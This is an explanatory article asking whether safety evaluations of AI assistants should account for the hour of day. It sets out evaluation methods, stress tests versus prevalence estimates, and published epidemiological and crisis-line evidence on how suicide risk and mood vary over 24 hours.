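# Should Safety Evaluations of AI Assistants Account for the Hour of Day?

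## What a safety evaluation samples, and why the hour might matter

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, mostly for everyday tasks such as schoolwork, programming or writing letters, and occasionally during a personal crisis. The companies that develop assistants run safety evaluations, usually before releasing a new model and often afterwards, to learn how the model responds when, for example, a user writes about suicide. Researchers have long studied whether suicide risk changes over the day. If it does, and if people's conversations with assistants change with it, an evaluation that ignores the hour might misstate how much harm an assistant does in use. Whether it would depends largely on the type of evaluation.

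### Prompts, responses and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. The simplest kind has a prompt, a response and a grader. The prompt may be a single line or a long conversation whose last message the model must answer. Responses vary between runs, so testers often give the model the same prompt several times, and Anthropic calls each attempt a trial.

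The grader, which scores the response, can be a few lines of code that look for a particular phrase, a person with relevant expertise, or a second language model working from written criteria. Code is cheap and repeatable but poor at nuance, while people are slow and expensive. Model graders can score free-form text at scale, though Anthropic advises calibrating them against human judgement.

OpenAI uses models to grade its safety tests on sensitive conversations, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model. The main score is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. The failure rate is the share of responses in a given kind of conversation that break the evaluator's safety standard, so a score of 0.9 means a failure rate of 10%.

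That standard is partly a matter of judgement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two competent evaluators could therefore report noticeably different failure rates for the same responses.

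The choice of prompts can move the result much further. A test's prompt distribution is the mix of messages or conversations it contains, and how often each kind occurs in it. The deployment distribution is the mix of conversations the assistant actually receives from users. The overall failure rate F is a weighted average:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here each w is the share of one kind of conversation and each f is the failure rate within that kind. Acute-risk conversations are those in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania or a similar emergency. A hypothetical model fails in 10% of these conversations and in 0.1% of all others. On a test with equal numbers of both, its failure rate is 5.05%. In a deployment where one conversation in 2,000 is acute-risk, the same model's failure rate is about 0.105%, almost 50 times lower.

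### Stress tests and prevalence estimates

Neither of those figures is wrong, because they measure different things. A stress test uses hard or severe cases to find failures, not to estimate how often they happen. A prevalence estimate measures how often a failure occurs in real use, so its prompts have to resemble the deployment distribution.

Most of the safety scores in OpenAI's system cards come from stress tests. OpenAI built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and its October 2025 addendum warned that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It used difficult cases because models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests, which were no longer useful for distinguishing better models from worse ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)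 likewise reports results on conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning about error rates and adds that its results for users under 18 should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's offline tests, which run without live users, as closer to a "worst case". These tests typically use very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad answers from past models, so the new model has to recover from them. OpenAI also measured undesired responses in live traffic during A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. The live measurements had wide error bars because the tests were small and the failures very rare.

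The two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test and slightly better in live traffic, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the live result. Noise may explain the difference, but the model could also have gotten worse at the hardest conversations while improving on more ordinary ones.

Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on stress tests because they cannot see the deployment distribution. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that real conversations are private and that companies usually cannot share them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, for example, outside testers tried more than 4,000 prompts. They discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly on more than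 a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent's side. This is good evidence that the alerts can fail. The test does not estimate how many families the failure affects, but testers can report the fault without that estimate.

An objection about the hour therefore has to differ for each kind of test. It applies to a stress test only if the test leaves out something people write at certain hours, such as a style of message or a combination of topics that its designers did not think of. New test cases would fill that gap. The test's share of acute-risk conversations does not need to match the share at three in the morning, because the testers never meant to match the mix at any hour.

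An estimate of how often failures occur depends on the mix of conversations sampled. An analyst who draws conversations only from weekday office hours will get the daily rate wrong if the rate differs at other hours. An analyst who draws at random from all hours will get the daily average right, apart from sampling error, without tracking the time, because busy and quiet hours enter the sample in proportion to their traffic. But the average can still hide an hour in which failures are several times as common. Someone comparing two models for release may need only the average, while someone deciding how many human reviewers to have on duty overnight needs the hourly figures.

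Correcting for the hour would not fix the cruder mistake of reading a stress test's failure rate as the prevalence of failures in ordinary use.

### How rare acute-risk conversations are

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how much of ChatGPT's use involves signs of a mental-health emergency.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
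| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (possible signs of an emergency) |

Roughly one weekly user in 670 had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and one message in 2,000 carried some sign of suicidal thinking. Based on 800 million weekly users, an article from the Australian Psychological Society put the two groups of users at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

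One column gives a share of messages and the other a share of users. The definitions for suicide also differ, because the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Dividing one share by the other would therefore not give the number of messages per person at risk. The units are easy to confuse. The German news site heise online, in its report *ChatGPT*, gave the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations, but OpenAI had counted users, each of whom may have had many conversations that week. The rows also overlap, because one person can show signs of both kinds of emergency.

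The share of messages is the more useful column for studying the hour of day because each message has a time, whereas a user who writes at noon and again at 3 a.m. counts only once in the weekly figure. However, OpenAI published both columns without a breakdown by hour, so they show how common the problem is overall but not how it varies over the day.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially, partly because the relevant conversations are hard to detect. A detector that finds most of them will also raise some false alarms, and when such conversations are this rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. If a detector caught 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, then in a million messages, at a true share of 0.01%, it would flag 99 real cases and 9,999 others. An hourly count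 of flagged messages would then mostly reflect how the false alarms vary over the day. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates alongside these estimates, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is at OpenAI.

Two later OpenAI updates do not revise these estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new shares. In May, OpenAI again described such cases as rare without giving a number. Applying the old 0.15% share to the new total would give about 1.35 million people a week, but this assumes the share has stayed the same, and OpenAI's models and user base have both changed since then.

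Rarity also explains why testers cannot rely on a small sample of real conversations. If one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 60% chance of containing none. Failures are rarer still, since the model handles some of these conversations properly. Sheahan and Carroll worked with about 100,000 conversations and calculated that a failure had to occur in roughly 0.003% of them to give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of at least one in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when p is about 3/n.

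Dividing the sample by hour makes rare failures much harder to detect. If those 100,000 conversations were spread evenly over 24 hours, each hour would have about 4,170, and a failure would need to occur in about 0.07% of an hour's conversations to have the same chance of appearing in the sample. A sample large enough for a reasonably good daily estimate can therefore be nearly useless for comparing 3 a.m. with 3 p.m.

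### Three questions about the hour

In sleep research, a circadian rhythm is a cycle of roughly 24 hours in alertness, body temperature, hormones and other bodily functions. The body's internal clock maintains this cycle, and daylight keeps it in step with the outside world. Sleep pressure is the drive to sleep, which builds up the longer a person stays awake and eases during sleep. For both, the relevant time is local time, meaning the time on the clock where the user is. A message that reaches a server at 03:00 Coordinated Universal Time may come from someone at lunch in Tokyo or someone getting ready for bed in New York.

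Asking whether evaluations should account for the hour runs together three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

The people using an assistant at 4 a.m. may differ from those using it at midday. They might include more night-shift workers, parents of newborns and people with insomnia. If those groups differ in how often they are in distress, the share of acute-risk conversations will change over the day even if no individual writes differently at night. Testing this requires usage records with reliable local times and some knowledge of who the users are.

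The hour may change what a person writes. The same person might ask about a spreadsheet in the afternoon and a divorce after midnight, or raise the same subject at both times in different words. Circadian rhythm, sleep pressure, and being alone with nobody else awake to talk to could each contribute. Comparing all night-time messages with all daytime messages cannot separate this effect from a change in who is online, so researchers have to follow the same people across hours to distinguish the two. Estimating prevalence doesn't require this distinction, because it needs only the mix of conversations in each hour. The cause matters more when designing a response, since a change in who is online and a change within each person may call for different help.

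A model produces its response from the text it receives, so the hour can affect that response only if it gets into the text, either because the user mentions it or because the company's software adds the date and time. The company could also make the service behave differently at certain hours, for instance by sending messages to another model when traffic is heavy. To test whether the hour matters, evaluators can keep the user's words fixed, change only the time, and compare the responses.

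In the weighted average above, the first two questions mainly concern the shares w, and the third the failure rates f. This division is approximate. If people in crisis write more ambiguously at night, the model could fail more often in night-time acute-risk conversations even if it treats any given message exactly as it would at noon. A higher failure rate at night in real traffic would therefore not be enough to show that the model responds to the hour itself.

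## How suicide risk and mood change over 24 hours

In the United States, more people die by suicide around noon than at any other time of day, but the risk per person awake is highest at about 3 a.m. Both figures come from the same death records. Far fewer people are awake at 3 a.m., so a smaller number of deaths is a higher rate.

The noon peak is in the raw count of events per hour, which doesn't account for how many people are awake or online. The 3 a.m. peak is in the wakefulness-adjusted risk, which divides the events in each hour by the number of people awake and compares the result with the average over the day. A hospital manager needs the raw count to decide how many staff to have on duty at each hour, but judging whether night is a more dangerous time to be awake requires the adjusted risk.

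### Dividing by the number of people awake

In *Nocturnal Wakefulness as a Previously Unrecognized Risk Factor for Suicide*, Perlis, Grandner and colleagues (2016) adjusted American suicide figures from 2003 to 2010 for how many people are awake at each hour, since only someone awake can act intentionally. The hours from midnight to 5:59 a.m. averaged 10.3% of the adjusted total each, and the other hours averaged 2.2%. An even spread would put about 4.2% in each hour. The hour starting at 2 a.m. had the highest share, 16.3%.

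Dividing suicides by the number of people awake can move the peak from midday to the early morning. Suppose that in a city of one million people, 19 residents die by suicide in the hour starting at noon over several years, and 5 in the hour starting at 3 a.m. If 950,000 people are awake at noon and 50,000 at 3 a.m., there are 2 deaths per 100,000 people awake at noon and 10 per 100,000 at 3 a.m. The risk per person awake is therefore five times as high at 3 a.m., even though only about a quarter as many people die in that hour.

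This result is sensitive to errors in the small number of people counted as awake at night. Suppose another 50,000 people were lying awake at 3 a.m. but told a survey they had been asleep. The true risk would then be 5 per 100,000, and the ratio to noon would fall from 5 to 2.5. Missing the same number of people at noon would change the noon figure by only about 5%.

Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night*, repeated the analysis with seven more years of data. They took 78,647 suicides between 2003 and 2017 from the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US government database that combines police reports, death certificates and medical examiners' records. Six states contributed at the start and 35 by the end. For wakefulness they used the American Time Use Survey, in which about 10,000 adults a year account for a full 24 hours by telephone.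 They matched the two sources by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. Leaving out the terms for personal characteristics, it has this form:

log(expected deaths in hour h) = log(people awake in hour h) + a + b_h

The term for people awake is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at one, so the rest of the model describes deaths per person awake. The constant a is the average over the 24 hours, and b_h is how far hour h departs from that average. Raising e to the power b_h gives the ratio of the hour's risk to the daily average. For example, b_h = 0 gives a ratio of 1, and b_h = 1.65 gives a ratio of 5.2.

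The raw counts peaked at noon. Tubbs and colleagues found 14,833 deaths at night, which they defined as 23:00 to 04:59, and 24,573 from 11:00 to 16:59. Night had about 19% of the deaths, though it made up 25% of the day. After the adjustment for wakefulness, risk was above average from midnight to 5 a.m. and peaked at 3 a.m., with a ratio of 5.20 (95% confidence interval 4.74 to 5.70). Tubbs and colleagues describe this as "520% greater" than average, but 5.20 times the average is 420% greater.

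That peak comes from a model that also controls for age, sex, race, ethnicity, military service and several facts about the person's circumstances. When the model controlled only for wakefulness, the peak was at 2 a.m. and almost the same height, 5.26, but with a much wider interval (3.26 to 8.47). The difference between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. is too small to be meaningful.

Among Japanese men, the raw count of suicides over about four decades was highest between midnight and 3 a.m., according to *The Mind After Midnight*, a 2022 review by Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people were awake.

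*Temporal variation in suicide in peri-urban Pretoria* (Onoya, Makwakwa and Motloba, 2021) examined 1,515 South African suicides and found the more familiar pattern of fewer deaths at night among men. In that group, 112 died between midnight and 4 a.m., the fewest of any four-hour period, and 270 died between 8 a.m. and noon, the most. Among women, the differences between periods were small enough to be due to chance. Onoya and colleagues present the American night-time findings as contrary to their own, but they did not divide by the number of people awake. The night-time count for men was 41% of the late-morning count, so the risk per man awake was higher at night in Pretoria too, unless at least 41% as many men were awake then as in the late morning, which seems unlikely.

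Onoya and colleagues also warn that the recorded time of death may differ from the time of the act, since a person may die hours later. Tubbs and colleagues used the time of the fatal injury, which is more relevant here.

### Differences between groups

Tubbs and colleagues tested whether the daily pattern differed between groups of people who died. The ratios below compare one group with another at the same hour, so they are not multiples of the daily average.

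| Group | Compared with | Hour of largest excess | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–24 | Ages 45–54 | About 4 a.m. | 3.11 (2.39–4.05) |
| Ages 25–34 | Ages 45–54 | About 4 a.m. | 2.15 (1.63–2.86) |
| Ages 65–74 | Ages 45–54 | 6 a.m. | 1.78 (1.40–2.25) |
| Ages 75 and over | Ages 45–54 | 6 a.m. | 2.25 (1.69–3.00) |
| Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | 2 a.m. | 2.32 (1.67–3.23) |
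| Blood alcohol of 80 mg/dL or more | No alcohol | 1 a.m. | 2.33 (1.88–2.89) |
| Blood alcohol below 80 mg/dL | No alcohol | Midnight | 1.68 (1.40–2.01) |
| Current conflict with a partner | No recorded conflict | 11 p.m. | 1.53 (1.24–1.89) |

The age pattern is probably the most reliable of these, because age was missing for only about 1% of the deaths, while blood alcohol results were missing for half. Among people with a result, 46% of those who died at night had a blood alcohol level of at least 80 mg/dL, compared with 20% of those who died in the afternoon. Drinking is also likely to keep people up late, so the figures can't separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of the hour.

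Tubbs and colleagues did not predict the 6 a.m. peak in older people, which falls outside their definition of night. They suggest it may be due to sleep inertia, the period of poor alertness just after waking, which affects older people more. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result.

People with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts had no detectable extra risk at night compared with people without one. Neither did people whom others had described as depressed at the time. However, the database sometimes records missing information as a "no", so the groups without a history probably include people who had one, which would hide any real difference.

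### The Mind after Midnight hypothesis

Perlis and colleagues suggested in 2016 that being awake at night might itself make a person more vulnerable. In the 2022 review, several of the same researchers, led by Tubbs, developed this idea into the Mind after Midnight hypothesis. Night here means the "biological night", the part of the 24 hours when a person's body clock promotes sleep, rather than a fixed range of clock hours. Someone who wakes for a minute or two and falls asleep again does not count as awake.

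Positive feelings are lowest between about 1 and 4 a.m. Negative feelings stay fairly steady through the day but peak sharply in those same hours. Tubbs and colleagues propose that a person awake at this time pays more attention to neutral or negative things and gives them too much emotional weight.

After sleep loss, people also make riskier decisions, and brain imaging suggests that they expect more from a possible reward while reacting less to a possible loss. At night, a drastic action may therefore seem likely to bring more relief than it would during the day. When the review came out, no study had examined how sleep loss and the body clock together affect the reward system.

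A rested person can usually check such an impulse. Doing so depends on executive function, which includes planning, weighing risks and holding back an action. These abilities rely heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is especially sensitive to sleep loss and may also tire faster at night. Some experiments put people on artificial day lengths, so that they are sometimes awake during their biological night without being short of sleep. In these experiments, electrical signs of sleep pressure were strongest over the prefrontal cortex at night.

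Isolation makes all of this more dangerous. Friends and family are asleep and many services are closed, so a person has fewer ways to interrupt a train of thought and others are less likely to step in. The 2022 review gives the example of a student with insomnia who broods over past relationships, comes to see every relationship as hopeless, and prepares to act while nobody else is awake. In the interviews for *Understanding the role of sleep in suicide risk*, people who had been suicidal and had trouble sleeping linked their greater vulnerability at night to the lack of activity around them. Participants in *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* also described having more suicidal thoughts when they were awake at night.

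Each step is plausible and has some evidence, but much of that evidence is indirect. The experiments on sleep loss and executive function that Tubbs and colleagues reviewed tested people the day after a bad night, not during the night. A person who performs badly at 10 a.m. after no sleep may or may not have been in the same state at 3 a.m. The researchers say that every part of the hypothesis still needs testing.

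The 2024 analysis gave the hypothesis some further support. It found extra night-time risk in young people and drinkers, as the hypothesis predicts, because the prefrontal cortex matures only at about 25 and alcohol impairs executive function. Homicide followed a similar daily pattern, peaking at 2 a.m. at 8.04 times the average after adjustment for wakefulness. Suicide and homicide have little else in common, and Tubbs and colleagues take the similar timing as a sign that night-time wakefulness contributes to both.

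The homicide argument seems weak. Drinking, a lack of witnesses and where people go at night could all raise the homicide figure without any change in the brain. The hypothesis is also about the people who lose control, but the database describes their victims. The data on depressed mood fit the hypothesis badly too. If low mood drives the risk, people who die at night should more often be in a depressed state, but the records described 31% of them this way, compared with 35% of those who died in the afternoon. Tubbs and colleagues reply that this measure may be too crude. They also reply that staying awake can briefly relieve depression, but that would count against the mood step of their own hypothesis.

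### Who is awake at 3 a.m.

A more basic objection is that people awake at 3 a.m. are not a random sample of the population. Some can't sleep because of pain, grief, alcohol or depression, and these may raise their risk of suicide at any hour.

Selection of this kind could produce the whole night-time excess. In the imaginary city, suppose that 10,000 residents are at high risk, the rest are at no risk, and a high-risk person who is awake has the same chance of dying in every hour of the clock, 1 in 500 over the period. At noon, 95% of both groups are awake, including 9,500 high-risk people, and 19 of them die. At 3 a.m., a quarter of the high-risk group is awake, or 2,500 people, and 5 of them die. Only about 5% of the other residents are awake then, which brings the total awake to 50,000. The deaths and the numbers awake are the same as before, so the ratio is still fivefold, even though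 being awake at 3 a.m. is no more dangerous for anyone in this city than being awake at noon.

Tubbs and colleagues acknowledge that people with suicidal thoughts are awake at night more often than others. Their model can't correct for this, because they had separate wakefulness estimates only for groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Differences in those characteristics don't seem to explain the peak, which hardly moved when the model controlled for them. But the researchers had no data on how individuals slept, and psychiatric diagnoses were missing for at least 80% of the deaths.

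If people with long-standing suicidal thoughts made up most of the night-time excess, a history of such thoughts should be much more common among those who died at night. It was slightly more common, recorded for 16.3% of them and for 13.2% of those who died in the afternoon. This is weak evidence that selection is not the whole explanation, because of the missing data and because someone in a recent crisis may have no history on record.

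The cause of the excess matters mainly for prevention. If the hour itself makes people more vulnerable, helping someone sleep through the night keeps them from being awake when they are most at risk. If the excess is entirely due to selection, meaning that people who are awake at night are already at higher risk, an extra hour of sleep at 3 a.m. prevents no more deaths than an extra hour at noon. Either way, the ratio describes a population, and Tubbs and colleagues warn against applying it to individual cases.

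### Following the same people through the day

Researchers can reduce the selection problem with ecological momentary assessment, in which the same people answer short questions on their phones several times a day. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 such studies of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in *Don't Miss the Moment* and found that suicidal thoughts often change substantially within hours. A single daily question would miss these changes.

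*Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans* (Brown, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring suicidal urges during the night. Brown and colleagues followed 32 American veterans for 28 days. All were living in a treatment unit and had post-traumatic stress disorder, insomnia and recent suicidal thoughts. Each morning the veterans reported when their urge to kill themselves had been strongest during the night, and how strong it had been. Each evening they did the same for the day. Brown and colleagues compared the number of peaks at each hour with the number they would expect given how many people are usually awake then. There were more peaks than expected at 10 and 11 p.m. and from 1 to 4 a.m., and fewer from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m.

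The method favours night-time peaks, so this result supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to. The expected numbers came from the general population, who are surely awake at 3 a.m. less often than veterans with insomnia. Veterans also reported the worst moment of the night and the worst moment of the day separately, so up to half of the reported peaks could come from the night, however few hours a veteran was awake then. They gave the night-time answers from memory the next morning.

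In the same study, veterans had slightly stronger urges on days after they had spent more of the night awake. An increase of one standard deviation in wakefulness was associated with an increase of only 0.07 standard deviations in the next day's strongest urge, and the relationship varied widely between individuals and was reversed for some. Night-time wakefulness did not predict the veterans' own ratings of their impulsiveness and self-control, which is some evidence against the executive-function step. However, those ratings covered the previous 24 hours, so they may have missed a short lapse during the night.

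In an earlier study that Kivelä and colleagues reviewed, 51 adults with current suicidal thoughts wore a smartwatch for a week. Short or poor sleep predicted suicidal thoughts the next day, but daytime suicidal thoughts did not predict worse sleep that night. This suggests that distress keeping people awake does not fully explain the link. However, both this study and the next-day analysis of the veterans concern the after-effects of a bad night, rather than the night itself, which the death records cover.

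Studies disagree about how suicidal thoughts change over the waking day. For *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) questioned 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week. Active suicidal thoughts, such as thinking about taking one's life, were stronger from 6 to 9 p.m. than earlier in the day. Passive thoughts, such as feeling that life is not worth living, showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that active thoughts were stronger in the evening because evenings on a ward have less structure than days filled with school and therapy. If so, the increase would be an effect of the timetable rather than the body clock.

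Contrary to the researchers' expectations, being alone made no significant difference to the adolescents' suicidal thoughts, although the thoughts were weaker when friends were present. This only slightly weakens the isolation step, since a patient alone in a hospital room still has staff nearby. The prompts stopped at 9 p.m. so the patients could rest, and some said afterwards that their suicidal thoughts had become stronger later in the evening.

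Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, found no daily pattern. They questioned 36 Norwegian adults five times a day between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. for ten days after discharge. The patients reported suicidal thoughts in about half of the completed surveys, and the thoughts were equally strong at all five times. The patients missed 40% of the surveys, and the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall over the day, so it could have overlooked a dip or peak in the middle. Even so, this result and the one from the German wards are about equally credible, and the evidence for a general evening rise in suicidal thoughts is weak.

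Studies of ordinary mood are much larger. Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025), in *Will things feel better in the morning?*, analysed about 900,000 survey responses from 49,218 adults in England between 2020 and 2022. People generally reported the best mental health and wellbeing early in the morning and the worst around midnight. The differences were small, at most about 10% of a standard deviation for symptoms of depression and anxiety and 15% for measures such as happiness. Loneliness hardly changed over the day.

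Most of the questions in that survey asked about the past week, which can't have become much worse over a single day. People's mood while answering probably affected how they remembered the week. They also chose when to respond, so someone having a bad day may have answered later, and Bu and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Their analysis covers only 6 a.m. to midnight because so few people responded at other times. It therefore shows that mood tends to decline late in the evening, but it doesn't cover the hours when suicide risk, adjusted for wakefulness, is highest.

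Freichel and O'Shea (2023), in *Suicidality and mood*, do have data for those hours, from 10,448 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who chose to take a test about self-harm on a research website. Low mood and the desire to die were both strongest at around 4 to 5 a.m. and weakest in the afternoon and evening. But different people took the test at different hours, so selection could again explain some of the pattern. Freichel and O'Shea note that the proportion of visitors with a history of suicide attempts or self-harm did not seem to vary much by hour, which makes it less likely that the peak simply reflects more people with that history visiting at night. Even so, someone who looks for a self-harm test at 4 a.m. may be in a worse state than someone with the same history who finds it at lunchtime.

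Researchers thus have the fewest repeated measurements of the same people for the hours that matter most. They can't just send prompts at 3 a.m., because a prompt that wakes someone creates the wakefulness they want to study. They could instead prompt only people who are already using their phones, and compare each person's answers at night with their answers by day. Some selection bias would remain, because people may be awake at 3 a.m. mostly on nights when something has already gone wrong.

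## When people contact crisis lines and emergency services

Crisis lines and ambulance services operate at 3 a.m., so their records cover the hours that surveys mostly miss. But the records include only people who got in touch, and the number who do depends on more than how many are in distress.

The choice of measure also matters, because the number of contacts, the share that are high-risk and the subjects people raise can each follow a different daily pattern. If a crisis line receives half as many calls at 4 a.m. as at 8 p.m., but the 4 a.m. callers are twice as likely to be in danger, the same number of people in danger call at each hour.

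### The number of contacts

Bellamy, Wilcock and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and characteristics of ‘calls of despair’*, counted 40,870 such calls to the Yorkshire Ambulance Service in northern England in 2023. A call of despair is one that involves suicidal ideation, drug or alcohol misuse, or both. The suicidal-ideation category also includes calls about suicide attempts. Bellamy and colleagues split the calls by weekday and three-hour period, and adding up the seven days gives these totals:

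| Time of call | All calls of despair | Suicidal-ideation calls | Suicidal-ideation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–02:59 | 5,322 | 2,412 | 45.3% |
| 03:00–05:59 | 2,810 | 1,350 | 48.0% |
| 06:00–08:59 | 2,212 | 1,070 | 48.4% |
| 09:00–11:59 | 4,269 | 2,110 | 49.4% |
| 12:00–14:59 | 5,426 | 2,708 | 49.9% |
| 15:00–17:59 | 6,404 | 3,267 | 51.0% |
| 18:00–20:59 | 7,103 | 3,560 | 50.1% |
| 21:00–23:59 | 7,324 | 3,518 | 48.0% |
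| Whole day | 40,870 | 19,995 | 48.9% |

The suicidal-ideation calls were most common between 6 p.m. and midnight (35.4%), followed by noon to 6 p.m. (29.9%), midnight to 6 a.m. (18.8%), and 6 a.m. to noon (15.9%). There were 38% as many of these calls from 3 to 6 a.m. as from 6 to 9 p.m. Far more people were surely awake in the evening, so the rate per person awake was probably higher at night, as it is for suicide deaths.

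In 2014, emergency calls about suicidal behaviour in the Spanish province of Málaga also peaked late in the day. In *Epidemiology of Suicidal Behavior in Malaga (Spain)*, Moreno-Küstner, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2019) counted 307 calls between midnight and 8 a.m., 589 between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and 832 between 4 p.m. and midnight. Calls before 8 a.m. made up 17.8% of the total, which the published table misprints as 18.8%.

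Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to anyone in distress, is busiest in Ireland between 6 and 10 p.m., according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s often long summer days people find most difficult’* (2022). Those four hours account for over a quarter of answered calls, compared with 17% if calls were spread evenly across the day. IrishHealthPro reported that in 2015–16, 63% of calls came between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and more than a third came between 6 p.m. and midnight, so less than 30% came between midnight and 6 a.m. The Irish Examiner's undated article *Samaritans* reported that 37% of a year's calls came between midnight and 6 a.m. Either the pattern changed between the two years or the charity counted differently.

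Crisis Text Line is an American service whose volunteers reply by text message. In *Giving (Night) Time*, an undated appeal for volunteers, it wrote that conversations "nearly double" during night shifts, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Eastern time. It gave no counts and did not say what it was comparing those shifts with. If conversations are twice as frequent per hour as in the rest of the day, those eight hours account for half of the total. However, the same shifts run from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. on the Pacific coast, so they include most of the evening there, when other services are also busy.

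The appeal also mentions that more than half of night-time texters are under 17. This doesn't distinguish them from daytime texters, because Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020) reports that 53% of all texters are under 17.

Data from national phone lines would be better evidence, but neither 988, the American suicide and crisis line, nor Lifeline Australia appears to publish contact counts by hour. For example, KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) gives monthly figures for 988's 23.3 million contacts since July 2022.

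The daily pattern also depends heavily on whom a service is for. *Trauma-Informed Support in a Dementia Helpline* reports that only 8 of 198 calls (4%) to a 24-hour dementia helpline in Scotland came between midnight and 6 a.m. About 20% of Yorkshire's calls of despair came during those hours.

### The share that are high-risk

In Yorkshire, the suicidal-ideation share of calls of despair was fairly steady over the day. It dipped just after midnight, largely because drug and alcohol calls rose sharply in the early hours of Saturday and Sunday. Between midnight and 3 a.m., the suicidal-ideation share was 40.7% on those days and 48.0% from Monday to Friday.

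An analyst who looked only at calls from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, would miss 69% of the suicidal-ideation calls but would still estimate their share of calls at 51.3%, close to the true 48.9%. The error is small because the share is similar during those hours and the rest of the week.

But these are shares of calls of despair, not of all ambulance calls. If people call less often about falls or chest pain at night, suicidal callers could make up a larger share of all callers then, even though their share of calls of despair hardly changes. Bellamy and colleagues also counted some possible suicide attempts as drug and alcohol calls, because "intentional" in the dispatchers' codes often meant only that the person had intended to take the substance.

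The share of users with suicidal ideation was also steady across the day in a messaging service. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* (Kohls, Guenthner and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,962 users of krisenchat, a German service that young people can contact at any hour through WhatsApp or SMS. Counsellors recorded suicidal ideation for 20.7% of them. The share ranged from about 19% to 23% depending on the four-hour period in which users first wrote, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It was highest between midnight and 4 a.m., but only 426 people made first contact then, so the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 27%. A modest night-time increase is therefore still plausible, though a large one is unlikely.

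Calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China, provide the strongest evidence that late-night callers are at higher risk. In *Adult female callers’ characteristics and mental health status*, Wei and Song (2023) analysed 15,580 calls from women between 2019 and 2022, excluding repeat calls and calls shorter than ten minutes. They classed a call as high-risk if the woman had suicidal thoughts and either a specific plan or a high score for other risk factors. They split the night into two periods, before and after midnight.

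| | Day (07:00–18:59) | First half of night (19:00–23:59) | Second half of night (00:00–06:59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6,328 | 5,785 | 3,467 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 16.5% | 8.9% | 11.0% |
| Suicide plan | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| High-risk calls | 31 (0.5%) | 49 (0.8%) | 41 (1.2%) |

A call after midnight was about 2.4 times as likely to be high-risk as a daytime call. This estimate is based on only 72 high-risk calls, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.5 to 3.8.

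Wei and Song's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 5.3 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8), though their discussion calls it a difference in risk. The ratio compares the odds that a call is high-risk after midnight with the odds during the day, for women with the same education, employment, marital status and level of depression.

The adjustment for depression probably explains much of the gap between 2.4 and 5.3. Severe depression was more common among daytime callers (2.2%, against 1.5% after midnight) and was very strongly associated with high-risk calls, so the remaining daytime risk looks lower after the adjustment. But the adjustment is questionable because depression also counts towards the score that makes a call high-risk. The unadjusted ratio is more useful to someone who wants to know how many night-time calls are high-risk.

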